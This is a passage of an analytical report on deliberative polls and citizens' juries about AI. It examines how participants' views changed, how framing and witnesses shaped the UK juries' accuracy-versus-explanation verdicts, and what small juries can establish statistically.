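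The day also raised participants' self-rated knowledge. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.38 points for AI, 0.52 for how the authorities settle refugees and 0.48 for how they choose people for sick-leave meetings. Arnesen and colleagues present the results as experimental support for earlier findings that people who know more about AI are more in favour of it. The experiment shows that the day raised both self-rated knowledge and support, but not that the first caused the second. Participants may, for example, have learned something but become more supportive of AI because the experts seemed trustworthy.

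Of the people who came, 61% had been through higher education, compared with 37% of those invited. The researchers repeated the analysis with weights that corrected for age, gender and county, and got almost the same results. The weights did not include education, so this check cannot show whether people with less schooling would have changed their minds as much.

### Five countries deliberate on AI agents

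The Community Forum that Meta and the Stanford lab held in October 2024 was much larger than the Norwegian poll and covered a different subject, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 887 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. About 1,000 others formed the control group. The organisers recruited separately in each country, so the forum was in effect five polls.

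CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants read background materials on the costs and benefits of 19 proposals, discussed the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts. The proposals were about how an agent should treat its own user, for instance what it should remember, rather than about automated decisions that an organisation makes about someone.

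The lab combined three questions to measure how many people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Country | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |

(India's change differs from the subtraction because of rounding.) Optimism rose elsewhere, but South Africans, who started out the least positive, barely changed their views after deliberating under the same format, so deliberation does not automatically raise optimism.

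The lab's table has no column for the control group, so these are plain before-and-after changes. If deliberation had no effect in Turkey, the Turkish control group would also have become almost 12 points more positive. That seems unlikely, but a drift of three or four points in that group would noticeably change the estimate.

After deliberating, participants viewed some claims made for AI more favourably, but not all. According to CDDRL, they agreed more that agents save companies time and make people more creative, and agreed less that proactive agents are intrusive. But they also agreed less that AI will make people feel less lonely, which fits the RSA jurors' view that a machine is a poor substitute for a person when someone needs empathy. Even so, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that the forum's participants supported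 human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and wanted the agent to tell them when it was doing so.

Participants preferred an agent that lets users actively choose what it remembers over one that remembers by default or asks only once. They were also more comfortable with an agent helping in a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. The forum seems to have made people curious, as the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants still found the more technical facts difficult, such as why AI systems sometimes produce false statements.

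Meta, which builds the kind of product the forum discussed, mainly emphasises participants' support for personalised AI. CDDRL gives more weight to transparency, consent and privacy. The two accounts can both be right, because participants supported personalisation on condition that they could see and control it.

### Recent US polls on glasses, agents and consumer protection

The lab and Meta held another forum in November 2025, with 319 Americans, about glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 9.0 points, to 47.2%. Yet participants became more opposed to letting the glasses act alone, as the table shows. The last column is the change in the average rating, apparently on a 0-to-10 scale.

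| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% | −0.76 |
| The glasses choose what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% | +0.04 |
| The user controls when the glasses process and capture | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% | +0.65 |
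| People decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public | 59.2% → 67.9% | 19.0% → 17.9% | 10.7% → 1.7% | +0.30 |
| No rules govern use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% | −1.04 |

The changes in rating for the second and fourth proposals are too small to distinguish from chance. Before-and-after percentages can also mislead when undecided people form an opinion. On the fourth proposal, support for personal choice rose by 8.7 points, but the share without an opinion fell by 9.0 points and opposition hardly changed, so the increase probably came mostly from people making up their minds rather than changing them. On the second proposal, support and opposition both rose.

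People can evidently become more optimistic about AI without becoming more willing to hand over control. The same participants could expect more good from AI and still want to decide for themselves when it records, for reasons such as bystanders' privacy and the risk of leaks. They made exceptions for emergencies and for users with disabilities.

Participants learned more about some topics than others. The share who could pick the right description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define a hallucination (a false statement by an AI model) rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who correctly answered a question about what kind of data language models use only rose from 12% to 13%. A much better understanding of how the technology works was therefore not what persuaded participants to want control.

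A control group completed both surveys here too, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares it with the participants only at the start, when the two groups rated all but two of the proposals similarly. This makes it less likely that the participants were unusual, but it does not account for any drift in opinion between the surveys.

#### Asking permission, even if it takes longer

Also in November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were industry partners. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's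 *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

People who have not deliberated also want a final say, so this wish may not come from deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that helped to vet the forum's materials, had surveyed more than a thousand people in several regions. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. Few of the other studies directly tested this trade-off between speed and human control. However, the respondents were thinking of their own money and health, where giving permission takes the user a moment, whereas other people have to wait when a court or a hospital has a person check every case.

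The lab's poll of October 2025 came closer to automated decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll's design but not its results. The poll's subject was a Colorado law on predictive algorithms that make decisions, and participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and developers' duties. There were 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. For an opinion that half the people hold, a sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado group can reveal only large differences.

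### Testing the parts of a deliberation

Comparing participants with a control group can show the effect of a whole deliberative event, but not the effect of each part. Nesta tested two of these parts in 36 workshops on AI in UK public services between July and November 2025. It randomly assigned 280 participants, who broadly reflected the UK population, to the workshops.

Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* compares workshops in which participants questioned an independent AI expert with workshops that left out this session but used the same materials, facilitators and digital platform. It reports no meaningful difference in how participants rated the discussion, how effective they thought the process was, or how far their attitudes moved. Enjoyment was 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale in the workshops with the expert, a difference that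 could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

The experiment measured what a live expert adds for people who have already received expert evidence, so it does not show that expert evidence has no effect. Everyone watched nine short animated videos that Nesta had made with experts and that had been independently checked for balance and accuracy. Nesta had also researched what participants were likely to ask, and the videos answered many of those questions. Measuring the effect of the evidence would take a third set of workshops with neither videos nor an expert.

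Nesta also acknowledges that the experiment used one expert and one topic, and that specialists who disagreed in front of participants might have made more difference. The experiment did not test whether people became better informed or reasoned better.

Nesta also compared online and in-person deliberation, holding 18 of the workshops online and 18 in person in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. Each lasted three and a half hours. According to Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, attitudes moved by a similar amount in both settings, and the only clear difference was in enjoyment, which averaged 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online. This is mildly reassuring about the online Norwegian and Stanford polls, although Nesta warns that its results may not hold on other platforms.

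Nesta argues that because the experiment could detect a half-point difference in enjoyment, any difference it missed elsewhere is probably smaller. But a smaller difference could still matter for attitudes. The average shift across the five attitudes was only 0.39 points on a five-point scale, so a difference of 0.2 points between the two settings would be about half of that shift.

The 0.39 is also a before-and-after figure, because every participant deliberated. Random assignment allows reliable comparisons between kinds of workshop, but not an estimate of the effect of attending a workshop compared with attending none. One of the five "attitudes" was how much people knew about AI in the public sector, which a day of videos should raise. If knowledge rose by one point, the other four (comfort, trust, expected benefit to society and a sense of influence) would have risen by an average of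 only 0.24.

Outside AI, Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* describes workshops on political party funding in which Nesta polled 72 people partway through to see which stage changed their opinions. Participants divided ten points among six possible reforms. Public funding received 13% of the points at first, 14% after expert videos and discussion, and 22% after participants learned how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties. Everyone saw the stages in the same order, so the foreign examples may have changed opinions only because the earlier material had prepared people for them.

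New facts and arguments may explain part of what deliberation changes, even when they don't come from other citizens. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which more than 4,000 Americans each talked to one of six AI models about a topic from an earlier deliberative poll, while a control group talked about travel. People's opinions tended to shift modestly in the same direction as those of the poll's participants.

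### Did deliberation bring the public closer to experts?

Checking this requires expert answers to the same questions. The experts Pew Research Center surveyed were far more positive about AI than the US public. But they were judging AI's effect on the country over 20 years, while Stanford's participants were judging its effect on their own lives, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless.

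The nearest match is from Norway, where fAIrgov, the project behind the Norwegian poll, also surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators about using AI to settle refugees. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* reports that administrators were the most supportive and citizens the least. The administrators are experts in public services rather than in AI, although they rated their own knowledge of AI highest of the three groups.

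Deliberation made citizens more supportive, so it moved them in the administrators' direction. Whether it brought them closer depends on how far apart the groups were. If the administrators' support is $g$ points above that of citizens who have not deliberated, and deliberation raises citizens' support by $d$, the gap afterwards is $|g - d|$. This is smaller than $g$ only if

$$g > \frac{d}{2}.$$

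If citizens' support rose by 0.94 points on the seven-point scale, the model's estimate for refugees, the gap would narrow only if the administrators had started more than 0.47 points ahead. If they were 1.5 points ahead, the gap would shrink to 0.56. If they were 0.3 ahead, citizens would end up 0.64 points more supportive than the administrators. fAIrgov's summary gives the order of the groups but not the distances between them. Citizens' support has also grown since the project began tracking it in 2018, so a gap measured in one year may not apply to a poll held in another.

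If the gap clearly narrowed, there would still be more than one possible explanation. Citizens might have learned facts that the administrators already knew, or simply adopted the outlook of the people who informed them. Nesta's pilot on Consult shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. An independent expert assessed the tool, and another AI expert and the tool's own developers reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance. But developers may sincerely believe that an account is balanced when it makes their tool look good. A Norwegian poll could begin to separate learning from deference by having administrators brief half the participants and refugees brief the other half.

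## Whether the findings survive a change of question, evidence or witnesses

The organisers of a deliberation decide what to ask, which options to offer and who will give evidence. These framing decisions can change people's answers without changing the facts. The two UK juries of 2019 are useful for studying such effects because the organisers published their materials and acknowledged several choices that may have favoured accuracy.

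The evidence on framing comes from members of the public. No study gave two versions of a question to both a public group and an expert panel, so the evidence can suggest how firm the jurors' verdicts are, but not whether experts' verdicts would be firmer.

### A forced choice and a single accuracy figure

According to van der Veer and colleagues, the juries' main question was "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" This wording presents accuracy as what people stand to lose. The organisers could have presented the same choice by asking whether AI systems should be as accurate as possible, even if nobody can explain their decisions. Their questions about each case, however, drew attention to the loss of explanation. They asked jurors how much it mattered that System C would give almost no explanation, but not how much it mattered that System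 A would be wrong a quarter of the time.

Some experts, including some at the ICO's roundtables, call the choice between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy because they think developers can also explain highly accurate systems. If they are right, the jurors' verdict still holds, but only as a conditional preference. Most jurors would pick the most accurate stroke system if the hospital had to give up explanations to get it, but their verdict doesn't establish that the hospital would have to.

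The ICO gave three reasons for forcing the choice anyway. It wanted to simplify matters for jurors, to make the systems clearly distinct, and to learn what people think of highly accurate but opaque systems, which were arguably rare in 2019 but might spread. The first two reasons are stronger than they may sound, because people who don't have to give anything up tend to call every value important. The physicians surveyed by Diprose and colleagues, for example, said this of explanation.

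Later in 2019, researchers at Google and the polling company Ipsos held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, described in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020). The cases drew heavily on the UK juries, and participants again chose between three systems, but this time they could be asked to weigh accuracy against a way to appeal or some form of oversight, as well as against an explanation. The discussions also brought out a quality that a vote between accuracy and explanation could not register. Woodruff and colleagues call it negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. They did not publish the votes because the voting procedure changed as the workshops went on, so we can't tell whether offering an appeal instead of an explanation would have changed the juries'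 results.

The accuracy figures are also open to question. Van der Veer and colleagues chose 75%, 85% and 95% to give jurors clear and consistent options, not to match the performance of real systems. The ICO concedes that it arguably overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and left out their robustness. Robustness is how well a system stays accurate when conditions change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

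How much this omission matters depends on how badly a system fails. Suppose System C is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions but only 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and a share $q$ of patients fall into the second group. Its overall accuracy is then

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.95 - 0.45q.$$

If Systems A and B lose no accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, System C becomes less accurate than B once more than 22% of patients are in such conditions, and less accurate than A once more than 44% are. A juror who knew about robustness might reasonably have switched from C to B, but would have had to be very pessimistic about C to prefer A on accuracy.

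A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of errors a system makes. System C is 95% accurate, so it would make 50 errors in 1,000 patients with a suspected stroke. If 100 of those patients had really had a stroke, the errors could be 50 false alarms, or they could be 50 missed strokes, half of the total. One Manchester juror wrote that System C "will save lives", but whether it would depends a good deal on which errors it makes.

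*Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021), a paper for the International Conference on Information Systems, reanalysed the juries' findings using additional metrics and the concept of ambivalence. McGrath acknowledges that the official report shows clear preferences for accuracy in some settings, but argues that the findings could have been different, partly because explanations can take different forms.

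The votes give this reading some support, since several jurors in the kidney case called an explanation important but still chose the system without one. Their choice also means that any ambivalence had little effect on the verdict. Researchers can reinterpret the answers jurors gave, but a reanalysis can't show how those jurors would have answered a different question.

### Different witnesses for different cases

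The kinds of witness also differed between cases. In the healthcare cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association, a charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such a system rather than be subject to its decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected how jurors made the trade-off.

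Different witnesses might have changed the findings, but it is not obvious in which direction. Someone waiting for a kidney probably cares most about getting a good match. The jurors did not hear from a rejected job applicant or someone facing prosecution, who might well have asked for reasons. If people affected by the decisions had testified in every case, the contrast between healthcare and the other cases could have been even larger. But a patient whose stroke a hospital had missed, or who had been passed over for a kidney without knowing why, might have persuaded jurors that explanations matter in healthcare too.

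The choice of witnesses is a more serious problem for the contrast between cases than the other framing choices, because the three systems, the accuracy figures and the questions were the same in all four cases. If these had been enough to make people choose accuracy, System C should have won in every case, but it got only 25% of the votes in recruitment and 22% in the police case. The shared framing could still have had more influence in healthcare, where errors are graver, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Any of these choices could have inflated the majorities for System C in healthcare, so their size is less certain than the contrast.

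The similar results in Coventry and Manchester suggest that the verdicts did not depend on which 18 people served on each jury. But both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so any bias in these would have affected both.

### The patient whom the system misjudges

Some people at the ICO's roundtables doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. The ICO agrees that its questions may have encouraged jurors to take the viewpoint of the majority, whom the system judges correctly. A version for the minority might read:

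> You are taken to hospital with a suspected stroke. System C gets your diagnosis wrong, as it does for 1 patient in 20, and neither you nor your doctor can find out why. Which system should the hospital have chosen?

This version is also biased. Suppose that in every 1,000 patients System A makes the same 50 errors as System C, plus 200 more. Both systems would misdiagnose those 50 patients, but System A is clearly better for them because its full explanation might expose the mistake. System C is better for the other 200 because it gets their diagnosis right. The rewritten question asks jurors to imagine being one of the 50 but never one of the 200, so it removes the main reason for choosing accuracy.

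A more balanced version would describe both the 50 patients whom System C misdiagnoses without an explanation and the 250 whom System A misdiagnoses with one. Jurors who thought about these patients might still choose System C, because the simplest way to help misdiagnosed patients is to prevent the wrong diagnoses.

A randomised test could compare the original question, the version for the 1 in 20 and the balanced version. Organisers would randomly assign each jury to one version and keep the witnesses, figures and time the same. They would then compare the share of jurors who choose System C under each version.

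Such a test would need far more people than the UK juries had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for System C from 86% to 66%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers need about 68 people per version if everyone answers independently. Jurors influence one another, however, so each adds less information. If the correlation between the opinions of jurors in the same group is 0.05, the number required for groups of 18 rises by a factor of

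$$1 + (18-1)\times 0.05 = 1.85,$$

to about 125 people, or seven juries per version. Twenty-one juries of five days each would be very expensive. Shorter events are more realistic, and Nesta managed to randomise people among 36 half-day workshops in 2025.

The test would be more informative if some people answered each version without deliberating. Let $F_0$ be the difference in support for System C between two versions among people who answer alone, and $F_1$ the same difference among people who have deliberated. Deliberation weakens the framing effect if $F_1$ is closer to zero than $F_0$. Running the same test with clinicians would show whether their answers depend on the wording as much as the public's do.

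### When discussion weakens a frame

Five days of discussion may not free jurors from the organisers' framing if they have all been given the same one. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested how discussion affects framing in an experiment on campaign finance reform in the United States. Participants read an article that presented the issue as a matter of either free speech or special interests, and the version they read affected their opinions. Some then discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect persisted after discussion when everyone in a group had read the same version, but disappeared when the group included readers of both.

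So discussion seems to weaken a frame's influence when someone presents a competing one. The UK juries met this condition on the choice between accuracy and explanation, because they heard an advocate for each side.

But the two advocates were arguing about which value to put first when they conflict. Every juror worked from the same scenario, which assumed that the values do conflict and that System C would be right 95% of the time. In this respect the juries were more like the groups whose members had all read the same article. The discussion therefore probably corrected for one-sided arguments much better than for assumptions that both sides shared. This extrapolates from short conversations about another subject, but it suggests a simple improvement, which is to add a witness who argues that the hospital can have both.

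#### An expert's list of risks

Witnesses can also affect which conditions jurors think of. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, examined their own influence on a one-day jury of 12 people in summer 2019. The jurors had to draw up criteria for data systems that people could trust. Two of the researchers were the expert witnesses and the third was the facilitator.

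Before hearing any expert, the jurors wrote a first list of criteria, on matters such as transparency, personal control and legal sanctions. Kennedy then presented five benefits and five risks of data systems. The last risk was technological dependency, the tendency to defer to a system because it seems objective and scientific. Most of the questions afterwards were about this risk. The jurors then added six criteria, four of them directly related to it, including that data should inform decisions but not make them.

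None of the six additions made the jurors' top five that morning, but by the end of the day the final list included a demand that there always be "human fail-safes". Kennedy and colleagues see this as evidence that experts are not neutral, even when they try to be balanced, because someone has to choose which risks to mention.

There was no second jury that heard a different list, so we can't rule out that these jurors would have asked for human oversight anyway. The RSA's jurors, who heard different witnesses, had also wanted a professional to be able to overrule the system. Still, the timing makes Kennedy's influence likely, which is a reason for caution about treating human involvement as a spontaneous public demand. Jurors in several countries could have reached the same conclusion because their witnesses raised the same risk.

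This is compatible with Nesta's finding that removing a live expert session made almost no difference. Nesta varied whether an expert was there to answer questions, while Kennedy and colleagues were concerned with what the expert chose to say.

### Organisers who set the agenda

Organisers can also keep a question off the agenda. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed every session of two citizens' panels for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The European Commission's 2023 panel brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, and the Belgian government's 2024 panel had 60 people discuss AI. Neither panel was about automated decisions in particular, and no experts deliberated on the same questions.

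The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Participants could discuss how to develop them but not whether to. The Belgian panel likewise started by assuming that AI would continue to develop, and its organisers stressed that Europe lagged behind the United States and China. The Brussels jury in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* had a similar limit.

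The evidence was also one-sided, according to Petit and Oleart. The virtual worlds panel watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault, with no critical view alongside it. A comedy troupe improvised answers during the session to the questions participants sent in for the experts. One participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse while the group was finalising its recommendations. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation.

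Participants in Belgium received no initial briefing on what AI is. Their reading and viewing list combined books by a president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind with science fiction such as *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none were from trade unions or critical digital rights campaigns. The organisers changed the speakers for the last session because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. This change is the most troubling detail, because adjusting the evidence in response to participants' opinions defeats the purpose of asking for them.

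Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that they gave existing policy an appearance of public support, though they accept that agreement between a panel and existing policy is not a problem in itself. They show convincingly that the organisers limited the discussion, but not how much this changed the outcome, because no comparable panel had a more open question or different speakers. They also observed only the French-speaking working groups in Belgium. Despite the organisers' limits, the Belgian participants named human involvement and human contact as founding principles and raised concerns about risk 14 times in their final texts.

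The UK juries had stronger safeguards than these panels. They had opposing advocates and independent scrutiny, and the researchers who interpreted the jurors' reasons had not helped to design the juries. These safeguards make it harder to favour one of the options, but they do less to limit organisers' control over which options are offered. Barisione (2012), quoted by Petit and Oleart, includes "defining the alternatives at stake" among the ways organisers control a deliberation. The RSA similarly wrote of its own jury that such discussions tend to be framed from the top down and may miss the questions most relevant to participants.

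### Do accuracy and explanation still conflict in 2026?

The UK jurors assumed that the best system would be the hardest to explain. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, says this perception leads many organisations to invest in opaque systems without checking whether simpler ones would do as well. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four empirical studies that found no clear inverse relationship between measures of accuracy and explainability. The trade-off may exist for some tasks but not others, so the jurors' 20-point gap between Systems A and C is not a reliable guide to what a particular hospital would face.

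The scenario's assumption that System C was more accurate than a human expert has also become more realistic since 2019. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This supports the ICO's decision to ask about highly accurate systems before they were common, but it doesn't settle the trade-off, because the study compared AI with physicians rather than an opaque system with an explainable one.

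Systems built on language models are also hard to class as offering either "full explanation" or "no explanation", because they can give reasons in words. A doctor can ask why the system suspects a stroke and get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what caused the output. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses a similar approach, post hoc explanation, as an attempt to make opaque systems easier to understand. These explanations are produced after the output, so they too may not match how the system works.

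A jury today would therefore need a fourth option, for a system that is right 95% of the time and gives plausible reasons that may be untrue. The usefulness of such reasons depends on what people want them for. If the reason given is a blocked artery on a scan, a doctor can check the scan, whether or not the artery led the system to its answer. Such reasons are much less useful for finding bias. A police force's system might attribute a decision about someone to their past offences when it was based on their postcode, and the explanation would then hide the problem that jurors wanted explanations to reveal. In the earlier notation, the value $v$ of such an explanation could be negative.

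#### Accuracy after a person has stepped in

Buijsman also challenges the idea that choosing the more accurate system leads to fewer errors. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and people often rely on AI too much or too little. If explanations help them judge when to trust the system, a less accurate but explainable system could produce better decisions.

Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruitment, one of the jurors' cases, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate, like System B, did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, like System A, apparently because they put in less effort. This shows that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. But the experiment varied accuracy rather than explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations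 would prevent this.

People can also trust a system too little. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was 86% accurate. Participants got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with the system. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, laypeople who were told a system was 95% accurate agreed with it only 81% of the time.

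A simple calculation shows what such a reviewer could do to System C. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and the reviewer agrees with the system 81% of the time but is no better than chance at choosing when to disagree. The final decision is then right in

$$0.81\times 0.95 + 0.19\times 0.05 \approx 78\%$$

of cases, barely better than System A working alone. With System A, the same reviewer would be right only 66% of the time. An explanation helps in this example only if it enables the reviewer to disagree in the right cases.

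The evidence that explanations help is mixed. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, showing people which features mattered most to a system, or what would have changed its output, produced little or no improvement. He replies that these methods didn't help people understand the system either, so the studies are weak evidence about what a good explanation could do. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on explanations that mostly don't exist yet. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check did reduce overreliance and improve performance.

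In an experiment by Spatola, participants solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and continued to do so when its accuracy dropped. Explanations may therefore be most valuable in unfamiliar conditions, and the jurors were not told how robust the systems would be in them.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, there is no case against it based on outcomes alone. The jurors' 95% figure was System C's accuracy on its own, though many of them expected a doctor to remain involved. To compare the systems properly, they would have needed to know how often the final decision is right after a doctor has used each one, and System C might not have come first on that measure.

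## Whether another group of citizens would reach the same verdict

Different questions, witnesses or jurors might have changed what the UK juries decided in 2019. The organisers held the same five-day event twice, with a different group of 18 people each time, so the two juries are a small replication. Comparing them can suggest how stable a deliberating public's verdict is, but not whether an expert panel's would be more stable, because no panel of experts voted on the four cases.

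Van der Veer and colleagues report that the two cities voted similarly on strokes, kidneys and the police case. In the two healthcare cases, the cities could not have differed much, because only five of the 36 jurors rejected System C for strokes and only three for kidneys. At least 13 of the 18 jurors in each city therefore chose it for strokes, and at least 15 for kidneys.

Recruitment was the exception. Manchester's votes split evenly, with six for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, which offered partial explanations. One Coventry juror chose System A and three chose System C. If the ICO had held only one jury, it would have found either no preference on recruitment or a large majority for partial explanations, depending on the city.

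The difference could still be due to chance. If the cities had the same underlying opinion and all 36 jurors voted independently, a gap this wide in support for System B would arise about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But recruitment stands out as the most different of four cases, and the chance that at least one of the four would differ this much is about 7%. The jurors had also talked to one another for days, so their votes weren't independent, which makes a gap between juries more likely.

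### What 36 votes can establish

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the share of people who would vote a certain way, allowing for the luck of who happened to be in the sample. Wilson's version works well for small samples. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ people choose an option, and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

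For the 31 jurors out of 36 who chose System C for strokes, this comes to about 71% to 94%.

That calculation treats the jurors as independent. To allow for their influence on one another, statisticians replace $n$ with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r},$$

where $m$ is the number of people in each group and $r$ is the correlation between the votes of people in the same group. If $r$ is 0.1, 36 jurors in two groups of 18 count as about 13 people. The table shows what this does to support for System C.

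| Case | Votes for System C | Interval if jurors are independent | Interval if $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 31 (86%) | 71% to 94% | 60% to 96% |
| Kidney matching | 33 (92%) | 78% to 97% | 66% to 98% |
| Recruitment | 9 (25%) | 14% to 41% | 9% to 52% |
| Criminal justice | 8 (22%) | 12% to 38% | 8% to 49% |

Even in the last column, the healthcare intervals don't overlap with the other two. The same people voted in all four cases, so an unusual set of jurors is unlikely to have produced the contrast. In the police case, however, the vote was too close to tell whether System A or System B was more popular. Fifteen jurors chose A and 13 chose B, and if all 28 had chosen by coin toss, the split would have been at least this uneven 85% of the time.

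The value of 0.1 for $r$ is an assumption, and two juries are far too few to determine the true value. At 0, the jurors count as 36 people, and at 1, when everyone on a jury votes the same way, they count as two. The recruitment votes alone suggest an $r$ of about 0.29, which would make the jurors count as six people, but the similar votes in the other cases suggest a much lower $r$.

Under this formula, a single jury of any size counts as no more than $1/r$ people, which is 10 if $r$ is 0.1. Organisers who want a more reliable verdict would therefore gain more from adding juries than from enlarging them. At that value of $r$, 36 people in six juries of six would count as 24, although each jury would hear a narrower range of experience than a larger one would.

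### Paired juries on health data

Other researchers have run pairs of citizens' juries on who may use people's medical records. These also show what happens when a second group considers the same question, though they were not about automated decisions and had no matching expert panels.

*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day UK juries of 17 people each. At the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported the use of records for research, so the juries differed by only one vote on the main question. On consent, 24 jurors wanted people to be able to opt out, six wanted researchers to ask first, and three wanted no consent process. These are combined totals, so the two juries could have differed widely on consent, as Manchester and Coventry did on recruitment, where 20 jurors in total chose System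 B. *Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) used the same design for two four-day juries, with different jurors but the same witnesses and facilitators.

The most detailed comparison, in *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* (Street, Fabrianesi and colleagues, 2021), comes from two juries near Sydney. One had 19 people in Parramatta, a fast-growing business centre, and the other had 20 in Wollongong, an older industrial area. The researchers asked them when governments may share health data with companies for research and development. All but one of the 39 supported sharing in principle. Both juries wanted an independent body to oversee it, penalties for misuse, and companies to pay for access. Street and colleagues conclude that the juries independently reached very similar recommendations, but there were some important differences.

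| Point | Parramatta | Wollongong |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Universities, government departments, and drug and device companies | Only government agencies handle raw data; companies apply to a panel |
| Consent | No recommendation, because jurors thought it unworkable | 13 would let the panel waive consent; 7 wanted people to be able to opt out |
| Publishing results | Not required if it would harm a company's commercial interests | Required if the results are of public interest or concern |

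The recommendations are similar partly because the organisers in both places gave small groups the same list of questions, such as who should oversee sharing and whether companies should face penalties. The recommendations were therefore bound to cover the same topics, but the jurors were free to give different answers. On oversight and penalties, jurors in both places gave mostly the same answers.

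The differences are hard to interpret because the two events were not quite identical. A drug industry representative spoke in Parramatta but was ill for the Wollongong jury, where members of the research team presented the industry's case instead. Parramatta's jurors ended up more accommodating to companies. The representative may have persuaded them, or the difference may reflect who was on each jury. In Parramatta, 68% of the jurors worked full time, compared with 42% in Wollongong, where a quarter of the jurors cared for someone with a chronic condition and many trusted government more than business.

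Juries in different studies seem to differ more. About 71% of the UK jurors wanted an opt-out, compared with 35% in Wollongong, even though the Australians were considering private companies, which people tend to trust less with their data. The Wollongong jurors could choose a trusted panel instead of individual consent, whereas the UK jurors voted between kinds of consent. Three juries in two countries are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the evidence on framing. Changing the people while keeping the materials may be a less demanding test than changing both.

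### Who applies to sit on a jury

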